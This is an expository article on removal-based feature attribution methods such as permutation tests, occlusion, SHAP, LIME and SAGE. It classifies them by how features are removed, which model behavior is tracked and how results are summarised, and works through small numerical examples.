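# Classifying feature attribution methods by removal, model behavior and summary

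## What feature attribution is, and why removing a feature needs a convention

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model by giving each of its inputs, called features, a numerical score for how much it influenced the model's behavior. The model is a function that an algorithm has tuned on past examples to take a fixed list of values and return a prediction. For example, a hospital's model might take a patient's age, body mass index and blood glucose and return a risk of diabetes. An image classifier takes the values of all the pixels and returns a probability for each kind of object it can recognize.

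People can understand a small linear model by reading its weights, but they can't do this with a neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees. An engineer still wants to know why such a model made a wrong prediction, and an applicant wants to know why the bank refused a loan. In their course slides *Feature importance explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) define a model explanation as an attempt to highlight why a model made a prediction.

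Attribution is one form of explanation. Feature selection is a coarser form that identifies a subset of influential features without scoring them. Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, while a global explanation concerns the model's behavior across a dataset. A feature's local and global scores can differ, because a feature that matters a great deal globally may hardly matter for a given patient.

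Covert and Lee put the literature at more than 100 papers. Much of it rests on one idea, which they illustrate with a doctor reading a scan. If covering part of the scan changes the diagnosis, that part mattered. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found this idea in 26 published methods, which they named removal-based explanations.

### Two ways of hiding a feature

The permutation test dates from 2001, when Breiman used it in *Random Forests* to examine a model made of many decision trees. It needs a trained model and a table of data with known answers, with one row per case and one column per feature.

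1. Run the model on the table and record its average error.
2. Shuffle one column, so that each patient receives some other patient's glucose reading. Leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered table and record the error again.
4. Take the rise in error as the feature's score, restore the column and move on to the next.

In symbols, for a model *f*, *n* rows and a loss function ℓ that measures the error of a prediction against the true answer *y*, the score of feature *i* is

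$$a_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x^j \text{ with } x_i \text{ shuffled}),\, y^j\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x^j),\, y^j\big).$$

Breiman tried the procedure on the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, using a forest that classified them as Republicans or Democrats by their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on issue 4 tripled the error. He then trained a forest on that issue alone, and its test error was 4.3%, about the same as with all 16 issues.

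Breiman measured error by the misclassification rate. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the manual for a commercial implementation, Breiman and Cutler withdrew that choice in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They kept the shuffling but recommended using the margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes.

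Occlusion comes from computer vision. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether an image classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They covered one part of the image at a time with a gray square and recorded the classifier's probability for the correct class at each position. The result is a map of how that probability changes with the square's position. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and with the ball still visible, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball".

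For a single feature the calculation is one subtraction. If *f_y(x)* is the probability of class *y* for the image *x*, then

$$a_i = f_y(x_1, \dots, x_d) - f_y(x_1, \dots, 0, \dots, x_d),$$

with the zero in position *i*. An image with *d* features takes *d* + 1 runs of the model, one for the intact image and one for each feature. Zeiler and Fergus drew a gray square, and the formula has a zero, but the two are close. They had subtracted the average value of each pixel from every image before training, so a pixel at its average reached the network as zero.

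A feature can be a single pixel or a patch of pixels, and the size of the patch affects the attribution map. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, occluded the same picture with squares of several sizes, and the map centered on the main subject only when the squares were large. They explained this by the network's nonlinearity, which means that the effect of hiding many pixels together is not the sum of the effects of hiding each one.

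Breiman wanted to rank features across a whole dataset, using random forests on tabular data, while Zeiler and Fergus wanted a map for a single photograph, using neural networks. Their procedures are nearly the same. Each destroys the information in one feature, leaves the rest of the input intact, reruns the unchanged model and reports the difference. Covert and Lee (2022) compare the two in *Removal-based explanations* because of this similarity.

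### Why a model cannot simply run without an input

Most models can't be run without one of their features, so methods hide the feature indirectly, such as by shuffling it or graying it out. For example, the network that Zeiler and Fergus trained takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors, and it can't run with fewer than all 150,528 numbers.

A formula from Ancona and colleagues shows the difficulty in miniature. Their model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

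$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

Suppose the second amount is unknown. Deleting the term 10*x*₂ gives the same prediction as assuming the person put nothing into the second investment. Filling in the average second investment would give a different prediction, and so would filling in the amount that people with this *x*₁ usually put into it. The formula doesn't determine which of these is right, because it wasn't designed to handle unknown amounts.

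Most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs, as Lundberg and Lee observed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). To get a prediction from only some of the features, one must therefore first decide how to treat the missing ones. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduce their rule for doing this "as a convention".

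Some methods avoid the invented values by training a second model without the feature. However, they then compare two different models, and the second may have learned to compensate for the missing feature by using the remaining ones.

That difference can reverse a conclusion about whether a feature is important. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other and predict the outcome well. Breiman noted that a random forest picks each of them about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, and both look important. If we instead retrain the model without one of them, it can get the same information from the other copy and the error does not change, so both look unimportant, as Covert and colleagues pointed out in their paper on additive importance measures. Both procedures measure error over a dataset and remove one feature at a time. Their results differ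 only because one removes a feature by shuffling its values and the other by retraining without it.

Breiman's diabetes data contain a milder case. Variable 2 ranked first in importance under shuffling, and variable 8 ranked second. Yet a forest trained on variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 reduced it only to 29.4%, because the two variables carry some of the same information. A high score under shuffling is therefore good evidence that the existing forest relies on a feature, but poor evidence that a new forest would need it.

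### Three choices

The convention for absence is one of three decisions that, according to Covert and colleagues in *Explaining by Removing*, fully specify a removal-based explanation:

- **Feature removal:** how the method obtains a prediction when some of the features are absent.
- **Model behavior:** which quantity the method tracks as features disappear.
- **Summary:** how the method turns the tracked values into a score for each feature, or into a selected subset.

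| Choice | Permutation test | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removal | Replace the feature's value with one from another row, drawn without regard to the other features | Set the feature to zero |
| Model behavior | Error over a whole dataset | Predicted probability of one class for one input |
| Summary | Remove one feature at a time and take the difference | Remove one feature at a time and take the difference |

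The need for a summary is easy to overlook because permutation tests and occlusion use the simplest possible one. A model with 20 features has 2²⁰ subsets of features, a little over a million, and one could in principle record the model's behavior on every one. These two methods use only 21, the full set and the 20 sets that each lack one feature. Other methods use many more, including those based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added.

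Covert and colleagues treat the three choices as independent, so any way of removing features can be combined with any model behavior and any summary. For example, one could shuffle features and track the prediction for a single input, or set features to zero and track the error over a dataset. The named methods use only some of the possible combinations.

### Where the classification came from

Researchers had tried to unify parts of this literature before. Lundberg and Lee's paper of 2017 defined additive feature attribution methods, whose explanations all take the form

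$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

where each *z′ᵢ* is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, and *φᵢ* is its score. They fitted six existing methods to this form. One was LIME, which fits a small linear model to the original model's predictions on altered copies of an input. Two others, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit backwards through a neural network, and the remaining three compute Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee then proved that only one set of scores of this form has three properties they considered desirable, and those scores are the Shapley values. From this they built SHAP, now among the most widely used methods of all.

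Their unification covers only local explanations, and a separate mapping, which translates zeros and ones back into real inputs, defines what it means for a feature to be absent. The six methods share a form for their scores, but the mapping differs between them. LIME sets an absent word's count to zero in text and replaces an absent image region with an average of its neighbors. DeepLIFT substitutes a reference value that the user picks, and one of the Shapley methods retrains the model.

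Ancona and colleagues came at the problem from calculus in the same year. They showed that four methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation among them, all multiply a gradient, or a modified gradient, by the input or by its distance from a reference input. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. Occlusion served them as an outside comparison, and they could rewrite it in similar terms, as the input times the average gradient while one feature moves from zero to its actual value. (They use "local" for methods that describe infinitesimal changes and "global" for methods that measure an effect against a reference input, which makes occlusion global in their vocabulary. In the more common usage, which this account follows, occlusion is local because it explains one prediction.)

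Covert and colleagues addressed global attribution in their 2020 paper on additive importance measures. They score a feature by the predictive power it contributes, meaning how much it reduces the model's expected error. They group existing methods by which subsets of features each describes accurately. Permutation tests and retraining without a feature cover the subsets with at most one feature missing. Models trained on a single feature cover those with at most one present. Their own method, SAGE, takes all subsets into account. Occlusion falls outside this scheme because it doesn't use the true answers and is applied to one image at a time.

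After these three papers, occlusion and the permutation test were still classified in separate families. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) placed them in a single framework. It circulated in preprints in 2020, and the full 90-page paper appeared the next year in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The framework covers local and global methods, and attribution as well as selection, which the earlier schemes had left out. Many researchers had already debated how to remove features, and a few had examined the other two choices. Covert and colleagues believed theirs was the first work to treat all three together.

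The framework is broader than its predecessors, but its 26 methods do not include DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation, both of which Lundberg and Lee had included.

### An example with two features

A very small model makes the consequences of each choice easy to check by hand. It has two features, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree 90% of the time, like two medical tests for the same condition. The four possible inputs therefore have these probabilities:

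| | *X*₂ = 0 | *X*₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| *X*₁ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The model *f(x₁, x₂) = x₁* returns the first feature and ignores the second. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which the prediction is 1.

When *x*₁ is hidden and *x*₂ stays at 1, the prediction depends on how absence is defined. Setting *x*₁ to zero reduces the prediction to 0. Averaging the prediction over all values of *X*₁, regardless of *x*₂, gives 0.5. Averaging it over the values that *X*₁ takes when *X*₂ is 1 gives 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. Occlusion subtracts the new prediction from the original, so the first feature's score is 1, 0.5 or 0.1, respectively.

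Hiding *x*₂ while keeping *x*₁ doesn't change the model's output under any of these conventions, which seems right for a feature the model never uses. But someone who sees only *x*₂ can still guess the output correctly nine times out of ten, and some methods give *x*₂ credit for that.

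## The first choice: how a feature is removed

The model *f(x₁, x₂) = x₁* takes two numbers, and the predictions 0, 0.5 and 0.9 came from three ways of running it with only *x*₂ available. Covert and colleagues describe all such ways with one kind of function, which takes an input and a list of the features it may use.

### Subset functions and subset extensions

Let *D* be the set of all features, *S* the features that a method keeps, and *S̄* the features that it removes. The symbol *x_S* stands for the values of the kept features. An ordinary model *f* takes only an input *x*, whereas a subset function *F* takes an input *x* and a subset *S*. It must also satisfy an invariance condition:

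$$F(x, S) = F(x', S) \quad \text{whenever} \quad x_S = x'_S.$$

For example, suppose two patients are 60 years old with a body mass index of 31, but one has twice the blood glucose of the other. If *S* contains only age and body mass index, *F* must return the same risk for both. Since the removed values do not affect the output, one can write *F(x_S)* instead of *F(x, S)*.

The easiest way to check the condition is to remove every feature. When *S* is empty, any two inputs agree on the kept features because there are none, so *F* must return the same number for every patient. This number is the prediction made without any information about the patient.

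A further condition connects *F* to the model that the method explains. A subset function is a subset extension of *f* if the two agree when nothing is missing:

$$F(x, D) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) uses the same two conditions in a different notation. *P_S(f)* is what remains of the model *f* after removing the features in *S*. It must not depend on those features, and removing no features must return *f*. The subscript lists the removed features, whereas in Covert and colleagues' notation it lists the kept ones.

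These conditions are weak. A model with *d* features has 2*ᵈ* feature subsets, and the extension condition fixes *F* on only one of them. A rule that returns *f(x)* when no feature is missing and 7 otherwise would satisfy both conditions. We can therefore use the definition to check whether a rule hides a feature, but not whether the resulting prediction is sensible.

Covert and colleagues found 14 removal rules in the literature. They fall into four families: replacing the missing values, averaging over many possible values, using a model trained to handle missing inputs, and training a separate model for each subset of features.

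### Replacing the missing values

Occlusion sets the removed features to zero, so *F(x_S) = f(x_S, 0)*. RISE, which hides many random parts of an image at once, does the same. Other methods let the user pick a default value *r* for each feature, such as gray for a pixel or the column average in a table:

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}).$$

Zeros are the special case *r* = 0. Both rules are forms of baseline removal, with *r* as the baseline.

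Under baseline removal, a feature whose value equals the baseline is already absent. Gevaert and Saeys illustrate this with the model *f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)* and a baseline of zero. For the input (0, 2), removing *x*₁ has no effect, whether or not *x*₂ is present, because *x*₁ is already zero. For the input (1, 2), removing *x*₁ has no effect while *x*₂ is present, but lowers the prediction from 1 to 0 if *x*₂ has already been removed.

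The result for (0, 2) depends on the baseline. If 1 replaces a missing *x*₁ and 0 replaces a missing *x*₂, removing *x*₁ after *x*₂ raises the prediction from 0 to 1.

The remaining replacement rules are for images, and the replacement varies from picture to picture:

- **Extended pixels:** Minimal image representation, which strips an image down to a small part that keeps its classification, extends the values of neighboring pixels into the gap.
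- **Generated content:** FIDO-CA, which searches for the region that best supports a classification, fills the gap using a generative model, a network trained to produce plausible content. A gap in a lawn would get grass.
- **Blur:** Meaningful Perturbations, which searches for a small region whose loss ruins the prediction, replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it and its own value.

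The invariance condition allows a replacement to depend on the kept pixels but not on the removed ones. For example, a method can fill a gap with the average color of the pixels around it. Using the average color of the removed pixels would break the condition, because two pictures that differ only inside the gap could then get different fillings.

### Averaging over possible values

Instead of choosing one replacement, a method can try many and average the model's outputs. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, write baseline, marginal and conditional removal as a single integral,

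$$F(x_S) = \int f(x_S, z)\, dP(z),$$

where *z* holds the values that stand in for the removed features. The three rules differ only in the distribution *P*. Baseline removal puts all the probability on one value, so it is an average over a single replacement.

Marginal removal draws the missing values from the data without regard to the kept features:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

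In practice, the program copies the missing values from other rows of the table and averages the predictions, as the SHAP software does by default. If a patient's glucose and body mass index are both missing, each pair of replacements comes from a single other patient, so the two values fit each other but may not fit the age that the method kept.

Quantitative Input Influence, a method that computes Shapley values, draws each missing feature separately, so the glucose value may come from one patient and the body mass index from another. Covert and colleagues call this distribution the product of marginals. Uniform removal draws each missing feature evenly from its range, regardless of how common each value is.

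Covert and colleagues list only one method under uniform removal, the 2010 version of IME, another early method based on Shapley values. They note that the original paper is ambiguous about which distribution it uses. Lundberg and Lee interpreted it as the training data, while other researchers interpreted it as uniform. Covert and colleagues chose the uniform interpretation.

Conditional removal takes the kept features into account:

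$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

For the hospital model, this would mean filling in the missing glucose value only from patients with the same age and body mass index. Few real datasets have enough exact matches, so most methods approximate this distribution. For example, Prediction Difference Analysis, a method for images, conditions a missing patch only on the pixels that border it.

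The model *f = x*₁ is too simple to separate all four of these rules, but *f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂* can. The features have the same probabilities as before, and the input is again (1, 1).

| Where the missing values come from | Both features missing | Only *x*₁ missing |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the range | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Product of marginals | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Joint marginal | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.45 | 0.9 |

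With both features missing, the joint marginal gives 0.45 because both features are 1 in 45% of the data. The product of marginals draws each feature separately and gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The uniform rule also gives 0.25, but only because 0 and 1 are equally common here.

Fumagalli and colleagues also proved that conditional and marginal removal are the same if the features are independent. They proved that if the model is linear, marginal removal is the same as setting each missing feature to its mean, even when the features depend on each other. The model *x₁x₂* is not linear, and setting both features to their mean of 0.5 gives 0.25 rather than 0.45. The means would give the right answer for this model if the features were independent, because it is linear in each feature separately.

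### Averaging inside a decision tree

TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, removes a feature without substituting a value for it. A decision tree sends each input down one branch at every split. When a split uses a removed feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and averages their predictions, weighted by the share of the data that took each branch.

The result can differ between trees that make the same predictions. For example, one tree for *f = x*₁ has a single split, on *x*₁. If only *x*₂ = 1 is available, TreeSHAP averages over the two branches and gets 0.5, because half of the data went each way.

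Another tree splits on *x*₂ first and then, in both branches, on *x*₁. It makes the same prediction as the smaller tree for every input. However, TreeSHAP now first follows the branch for *x*₂ = 1, where 90% of the data has *x*₁ = 1, so it gets 0.9.

The rule therefore imitates marginal removal in one tree and conditional removal in the other. Covert and colleagues describe it as a rough approximation of conditional removal, because it conditions only on coarse information about features earlier in the tree. The rule still satisfies both conditions for a subset extension, which shows that *f* as a function need not determine *F*. Two models with identical predictions can get different explanations because the software arranged their splits differently.

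### Averaging with causal knowledge

Researchers have also used rules outside the catalog of 14. One of them asks what would happen if somebody set the kept features to their values, which is different from observing that they have those values. The standard notation for this is Judea Pearl's do-operator:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big].$$

*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) lists this alongside marginal and conditional removal as a third option for the reference distribution.

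In the example with *f = x*₁, the prediction from *x*₂ = 1 depends on how the two features are causally related. If *X*₂ causes *X*₁, then setting *X*₂ to 1 makes *X*₁ equal to 1 in 90% of cases, and the prediction is 0.9. If *X*₁ causes *X*₂, or if some other variable causes both, then changing *X*₂ doesn't change *X*₁, and the prediction is 0.5. The probabilities of the four possible inputs are the same in each case, so the user has to supply the causal order. *Rational Shapley Values* uses partial causal orderings of the features, because analysts often have these when they lack anything more detailed.

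The terminology is confusing because many papers call marginal removal "interventional". Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a feature of a real object from the number that a user feeds into the model. Changing one of these numbers doesn't change the others, whatever the causal relationships between the real features. The missing inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution, which is marginal removal. To avoid confusion, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses "causal" for the version that accounts for real-world causes.

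### Training a model to handle missing inputs

A surrogate model is a second model that learns to reproduce the original model's predictions from incomplete inputs. During training, the program hides a random subset of the features behind a value such as zero, ideally one that never occurs in the data. It then adjusts the surrogate to bring its prediction closer to what the original model predicted from the complete input. For one input *x* and one random subset *S*, the error is

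$$\ell\big(F(x_S),\, f(x)\big),$$

and training makes the average of this error over all inputs and subsets as small as possible.

If the loss ℓ is squared error, the best possible surrogate returns the average of *f* over all inputs that share the kept values. Training a surrogate is therefore another way to approximate conditional removal, and it doesn't require a model of how the features are distributed. L2X and REAL-X, which select the most informative features of an input, both train a surrogate.

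Another option is to train the original model with missing features from the start. The procedure is nearly the same, but the target is the true answer *y* instead of another model's prediction, so the error for one input becomes *ℓ(F(x_S), y)*.

INVASE, another feature selection method, trains its model with missing features, which it represents by zeros. Its formula, *F(x_S) = f(x_S, 0)*, is identical to the one for occlusion, but a model trained with missing features has learned to treat a zero as a missing value, while an ordinary network treats it as a measurement like any other. Interpreting a removal rule therefore requires knowing how the model was trained as well as the formula.

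### Training a separate model for each subset

The original version of IME, from 2009, trains a new model *f_S* for every subset of features and uses *F(x_S) = f_S(x_S)*. Each model receives every feature it was trained on, but 20 features would require more than a million models. Shapley Net Effects does the same with linear models, which are quick to train. Other methods avoid most of this computation by training only a few of the models, such as those that each leave out one feature.

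The targets are again the true answers rather than the original model's predictions. A surrogate trained on those predictions will learn to reproduce any systematic error in them, whereas a separate model is not trained to do so.

### The subset function in the two-feature example

For the model *f = x*₁ and the input (1, 1), the main rules give these values of *F*:

| Removal rule | No features | Only *x*₁ | Only *x*₂ | Both features |
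|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baseline of ones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The values for both features agree because the extension condition requires it. The values for *x*₁ alone agree because the model uses no other feature. The values differ only when *x*₁ is missing.

With a baseline of ones, the input is identical to the baseline, so removing features changes nothing. Any explanation that uses this rule will assign no effect to either feature, even though the model returns *x*₁. With a baseline of zeros, *x*₁ accounts for the entire prediction.

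Adding *x*₂ never changes the prediction under marginal removal, but under conditional removal, adding it to an empty set raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. Janzing and colleagues use the same model with two features that always agree, in which case conditional removal raises the prediction to 1. They consider this increase a mistake because the model ignores *x*₂, whereas Covert and colleagues prefer conditional removal.

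Several other rules give the same values as marginal removal in this example. Uniform removal and the product of marginals match it because *x*₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and setting each missing feature to its mean matches it because the model is linear. A perfect surrogate trained with squared error would give the same values as conditional removal.

### Rules that leave traces of the removed values

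Covert and colleagues point out that two of the 14 rules, blurring and LIME's rule for tables, are not subset functions. Both return the original prediction when no features are missing, but they violate the invariance condition when any feature is missing.

By default, LIME's software removes a categorical feature from tabular data by replacing its value with a different category. It removes a continuous feature by dividing the feature's range into bins and drawing a value from a different bin. The replacement therefore depends on the value that LIME is supposed to have removed.

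In the two-feature example, *x*₁ has only one other possible value. If we remove *x*₁ from (1, 1), LIME's rule replaces it with 0 and the model predicts 0. If we remove it from (0, 1), the rule replaces it with 1 and the model predicts 1. The kept feature is the same in both cases, but the predictions differ. Anyone who knew the rule could work out the removed value exactly.

This rule would make more sense if we wanted to know what the model would predict for some other value of the feature, rather than what it would predict if the feature were unknown.

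The leak also gets smaller as the number of categories grows. With 100 equally common categories, excluding the true one barely changes the average. But the invariance condition doesn't measure the size of a leak, so a rule that leaks 1% of the information fails it just as a rule that leaks everything does.

Gevaert and Saeys classify LIME differently from Covert and colleagues, who accept the version for images and reject the one for tables. Gevaert and Saeys describe the version for tables as replacing features with a baseline, like occlusion, so it passes their conditions. They have doubts about the version for images because LIME first divides each image into segments, and the number of segments varies, so two images don't have the same features. Part of the disagreement is about which procedure "LIME" refers to, since Covert and colleagues follow the software's defaults.

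Blurring fails to remove a feature because a blurred pixel still contains some of its original value. Suppose a blur replaces *x*₁ with 0.75*x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂, and *x*₂ is 1. The result is 1 if *x*₁ is 1, and 0.25 if *x*₁ is 0. A stronger blur brings these results closer, but they still differ as long as *x*₁ has any weight. In a photograph, blurring removes fine details but leaves large shapes such as mountains visible.

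Meaningful Perturbations and RISE also use masks with values between 0 and 1, so a pixel can be partly removed. If RISE multiplies a pixel by 0.5, the pixel gets darker, but its original value still affects the prediction. The definition doesn't allow this, because a feature is either in *S* or not. Covert and colleagues therefore simplify both methods to masks of zeros and ones, and they list such changes in an appendix.

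### Rules that strain the definition

FIDO-CA replaces removed features with a single random draw from its generative model. In the two-feature example, with *x*₂ = 1, a perfect generator would fill in *x*₁ = 1 nine times out of ten. *F* would therefore be 1 on most runs and 0 on the rest, never 0.9. This means *F* is not strictly a subset function, which must give one value for each input and subset.

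There are two easy ways to fix this. The first reuses the same draw whenever the kept values are the same, which makes *F* a proper function, but its value still depends on a random draw. The second averages many draws, which turns the rule into conditional removal. With 100 draws, the average in this example would typically be within about 0.03 of the correct value.

Covert and colleagues treat the single draw as an estimate of this average. The rule hides the missing feature even without this fix, because the probability of each outcome depends only on the kept features. The only problem is that the definition was written for rules without randomness.

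L2X has a less obvious problem because it trains its surrogate together with a second network that sees the complete input and chooses which features to show. That choice can reveal the values of the hidden features.

For example, suppose the network passes only *x*₂ to the surrogate when *x*₁ is 1 and passes nothing when *x*₁ is 0. The surrogate can learn to predict 1 when it receives *x*₂ and 0 when it receives nothing. It will then reproduce *f = x*₁ perfectly without ever receiving *x*₁, and *x*₂ will appear to contain all the information needed to predict *f*.

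This surrogate satisfies the invariance condition, which requires *F* to ignore the removed values but allows it to use *S* itself. Here *S* contains the answer, so avoiding the leak requires a restriction on training rather than on *F*. REAL-X, which was designed to solve this problem, trains its surrogate on subsets chosen independently of the input.

Surrogates also satisfy the extension condition only approximately, since a trained copy rarely matches the original exactly. Using the original model whenever no features are missing would satisfy the condition exactly, but then the effect of removing one feature would include the difference between the two models.

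The extension condition excludes some proposals. Gevaert and Saeys list a rule called the joint baseline distribution, which multiplies the prediction by the probability of the altered input so that unrealistic inputs count for less. Their formula applies this multiplication even when no feature is missing. In the two-feature example, the input (1, 1) has a probability of 0.45, so the formula gives 0.45 instead of the model's prediction of 1. As printed, the rule therefore fails the extension condition, which Gevaert and Saeys set for every removal rule.

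Separate models for each subset of features satisfy both conditions, but only the prediction from all the features has to come from the model being explained. Suppose the true answer *Y* always equals *X*₂, and the model being explained is a poor one that takes both features and returns *x*₁. Well-trained models for the smaller subsets would predict 0.5 from no features, 0.9 from *x*₁ = 1, and 1 from *x*₂ = 1. With both features, *F* returns the poor model's prediction, as the extension condition requires. These numbers make *x*₂ look more informative than *x*₁, although the poor model ignores *x*₂.

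Gevaert and Saeys reach a similar conclusion about retraining without one feature at a time. They accept it as a valid removal rule but say it describes the learning algorithm rather than a particular trained model. For instance, a high score means that random forests in general benefit from the feature, not that this particular forest uses it.

In their notation, the formula for the retrained model contains the learning algorithm and the remaining data, but not the original model *f*. Retraining on all the features would reproduce *f* only if *f* came from the same algorithm and data, and if training gave the same result every time.

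A stricter definition could require every value of *F* to come from the original model. That would exclude five of the 26 methods, including Shapley Net Effects and the original IME. Covert and colleagues keep these five but note that the methods' predictions from smaller subsets are not based on the full model.

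## The second choice: which model behavior is tracked

A subset function *F* returns a prediction from any subset of the features. To score a feature, we need a single number for each subset, and the prediction may not be a suitable one. A classifier returns a probability for every class, so we have to pick one class or combine the probabilities. An engineer looking for the cause of a model's mistakes wants to know the prediction's error, which also depends on the correct answer.

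The number comes from a set function

$$u: \mathcal{P}(D) \to \mathbb{R},$$

which assigns a real number to every subset *S*. For a model with two features, *u* consists of four numbers. Covert and colleagues point out that *u* can track virtually any quantity that a program computes from incomplete inputs, including the activity of a hidden layer in a neural network. The 26 methods in their catalog use six quantities.

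### Six behaviors

Most methods track the prediction for a single input *x*:

$$u_x(S) = F(x_S).$$

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all do this. If the model returns a probability for each class, they usually track the probability of the class the user is interested in.

The other five behaviors use a loss function ℓ. LossSHAP, a variant of SHAP, compares the prediction with the true label *y*:

$$v_{xy}(S) = -\ell\big(u_x(S),\, y\big).$$

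Loss falls as predictions improve, so the minus sign means that higher values are better. CXPlain tracks the same quantity but sets one feature at a time to zero, so it is occlusion applied to the loss instead of the prediction.

An input doesn't always determine its label. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and a score based on one outcome partly reflects luck. INVASE therefore averages over the labels that could have occurred:

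$$v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \mid X = x}\big[v_{xY}(S)\big].$$

Averaging over the inputs as well gives the loss over a whole dataset, which permutation tests and SAGE track:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{XY}\big[v_{XY}(S)\big].$$

The last two behaviors replace the true label with the model's own prediction from all the features. L2X and REAL-X do this for a single input. Shapley Effects, which measures how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each feature, averages the result over the dataset:

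$$w_x(S) = -\ell\big(u_x(S),\, u_x(D)\big), \qquad w(S) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[w_X(S)\big].$$

These two need no labels, but they treat the full prediction as correct. If a feature causes a serious mistake, it will score well because it helps to reproduce the mistake. (Under suitable conditions, all six behaviors also measure the information that the features carry.)

### Moving the prediction and improving it

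For the model *f* = *x*₁ and the input (1, 1), conditional removal gave the predictions 0.5, 1, 0.9 and 1. The other behaviors require a loss and labels. Let the loss be squared error, and suppose the label matches *x*₁ in 80% of cases, whatever the value of *x*₂. The model is then overconfident, because it always predicts *x*₁ with certainty.

| Behavior | No features | Only *x*₁ | Only *x*₂ | Both features |
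|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Negative loss, label 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Negative loss, label 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.81 | −1 |
| Averaged over possible labels | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| Averaged over the dataset | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.218 | −0.20 |
| Against the model's own output | −0.25 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Against its own output, over the dataset | −0.25 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |

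Adding *x*₁ to an empty set raises the prediction by 0.5. The same step raises the negative loss by 0.25 if the label is 1 and lowers it by 0.75 if the label is 0, even though the model uses *x*₁ the same way in both cases. When we track the prediction, a feature is important if it moves the output, whereas when we track the loss, it is important if it makes the output more accurate. A feature that moves the output far in the wrong direction therefore gets a large negative score when we track the loss.

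When we average over the possible labels, adding *x*₁ to an empty set improves the value by 0.05, while adding *x*₂ improves it by 0.08, even though the model ignores *x*₂. This is because the prediction from *x*₂ alone is 0.9, which is closer to the true probability of 0.8 than the prediction of 1 from *x*₁. Over the whole dataset, *x*₁ improves the value more than *x*₂ does, by 0.05 compared with 0.032, because *x*₂ moves the prediction in the wrong direction in the 10% of cases where the features disagree.

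### Why SAGE scores are averages of LossSHAP scores

LossSHAP computes Shapley values of the loss on one example, and SAGE computes them for the loss over a dataset. Shapley values are linear, so averaging several set functions also averages their scores. Because SAGE's set function *v* is the average of LossSHAP's functions *v_xy*, a feature's SAGE score is the average of its LossSHAP scores over all the examples, as Covert and colleagues showed in 2020.

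We can check this in the two-feature example. With two features, the Shapley value is the mean of a feature's contribution when it comes first and its contribution when it comes second. There are four kinds of cases:

| Case | Share of data | LossSHAP score of *x*₁ | LossSHAP score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features agree, label matches *x*₁ | 72% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Features agree, label differs from *x*₁ | 18% | −0.47 | −0.28 |
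| Features disagree, label matches *x*₁ | 8% | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| Features disagree, label differs from *x*₁ | 2% | −0.87 | 0.12 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 0.034 | 0.016 |

The dataset row of the earlier table gives the same 0.034 for *x*₁, as the mean of 0.05 and 0.018. The average is small even though individual cases can have large effects, some helpful and some harmful. In practice, SAGE estimates the average directly, because explaining every example separately takes much more computation.

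In this example, averaging ordinary SHAP scores would instead give zero for both features, because the effects that raise some predictions cancel those that lower others.

### Probability or log-odds

Methods for classifiers can also track the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of the probability *p*. This choice can change which feature appears most important.

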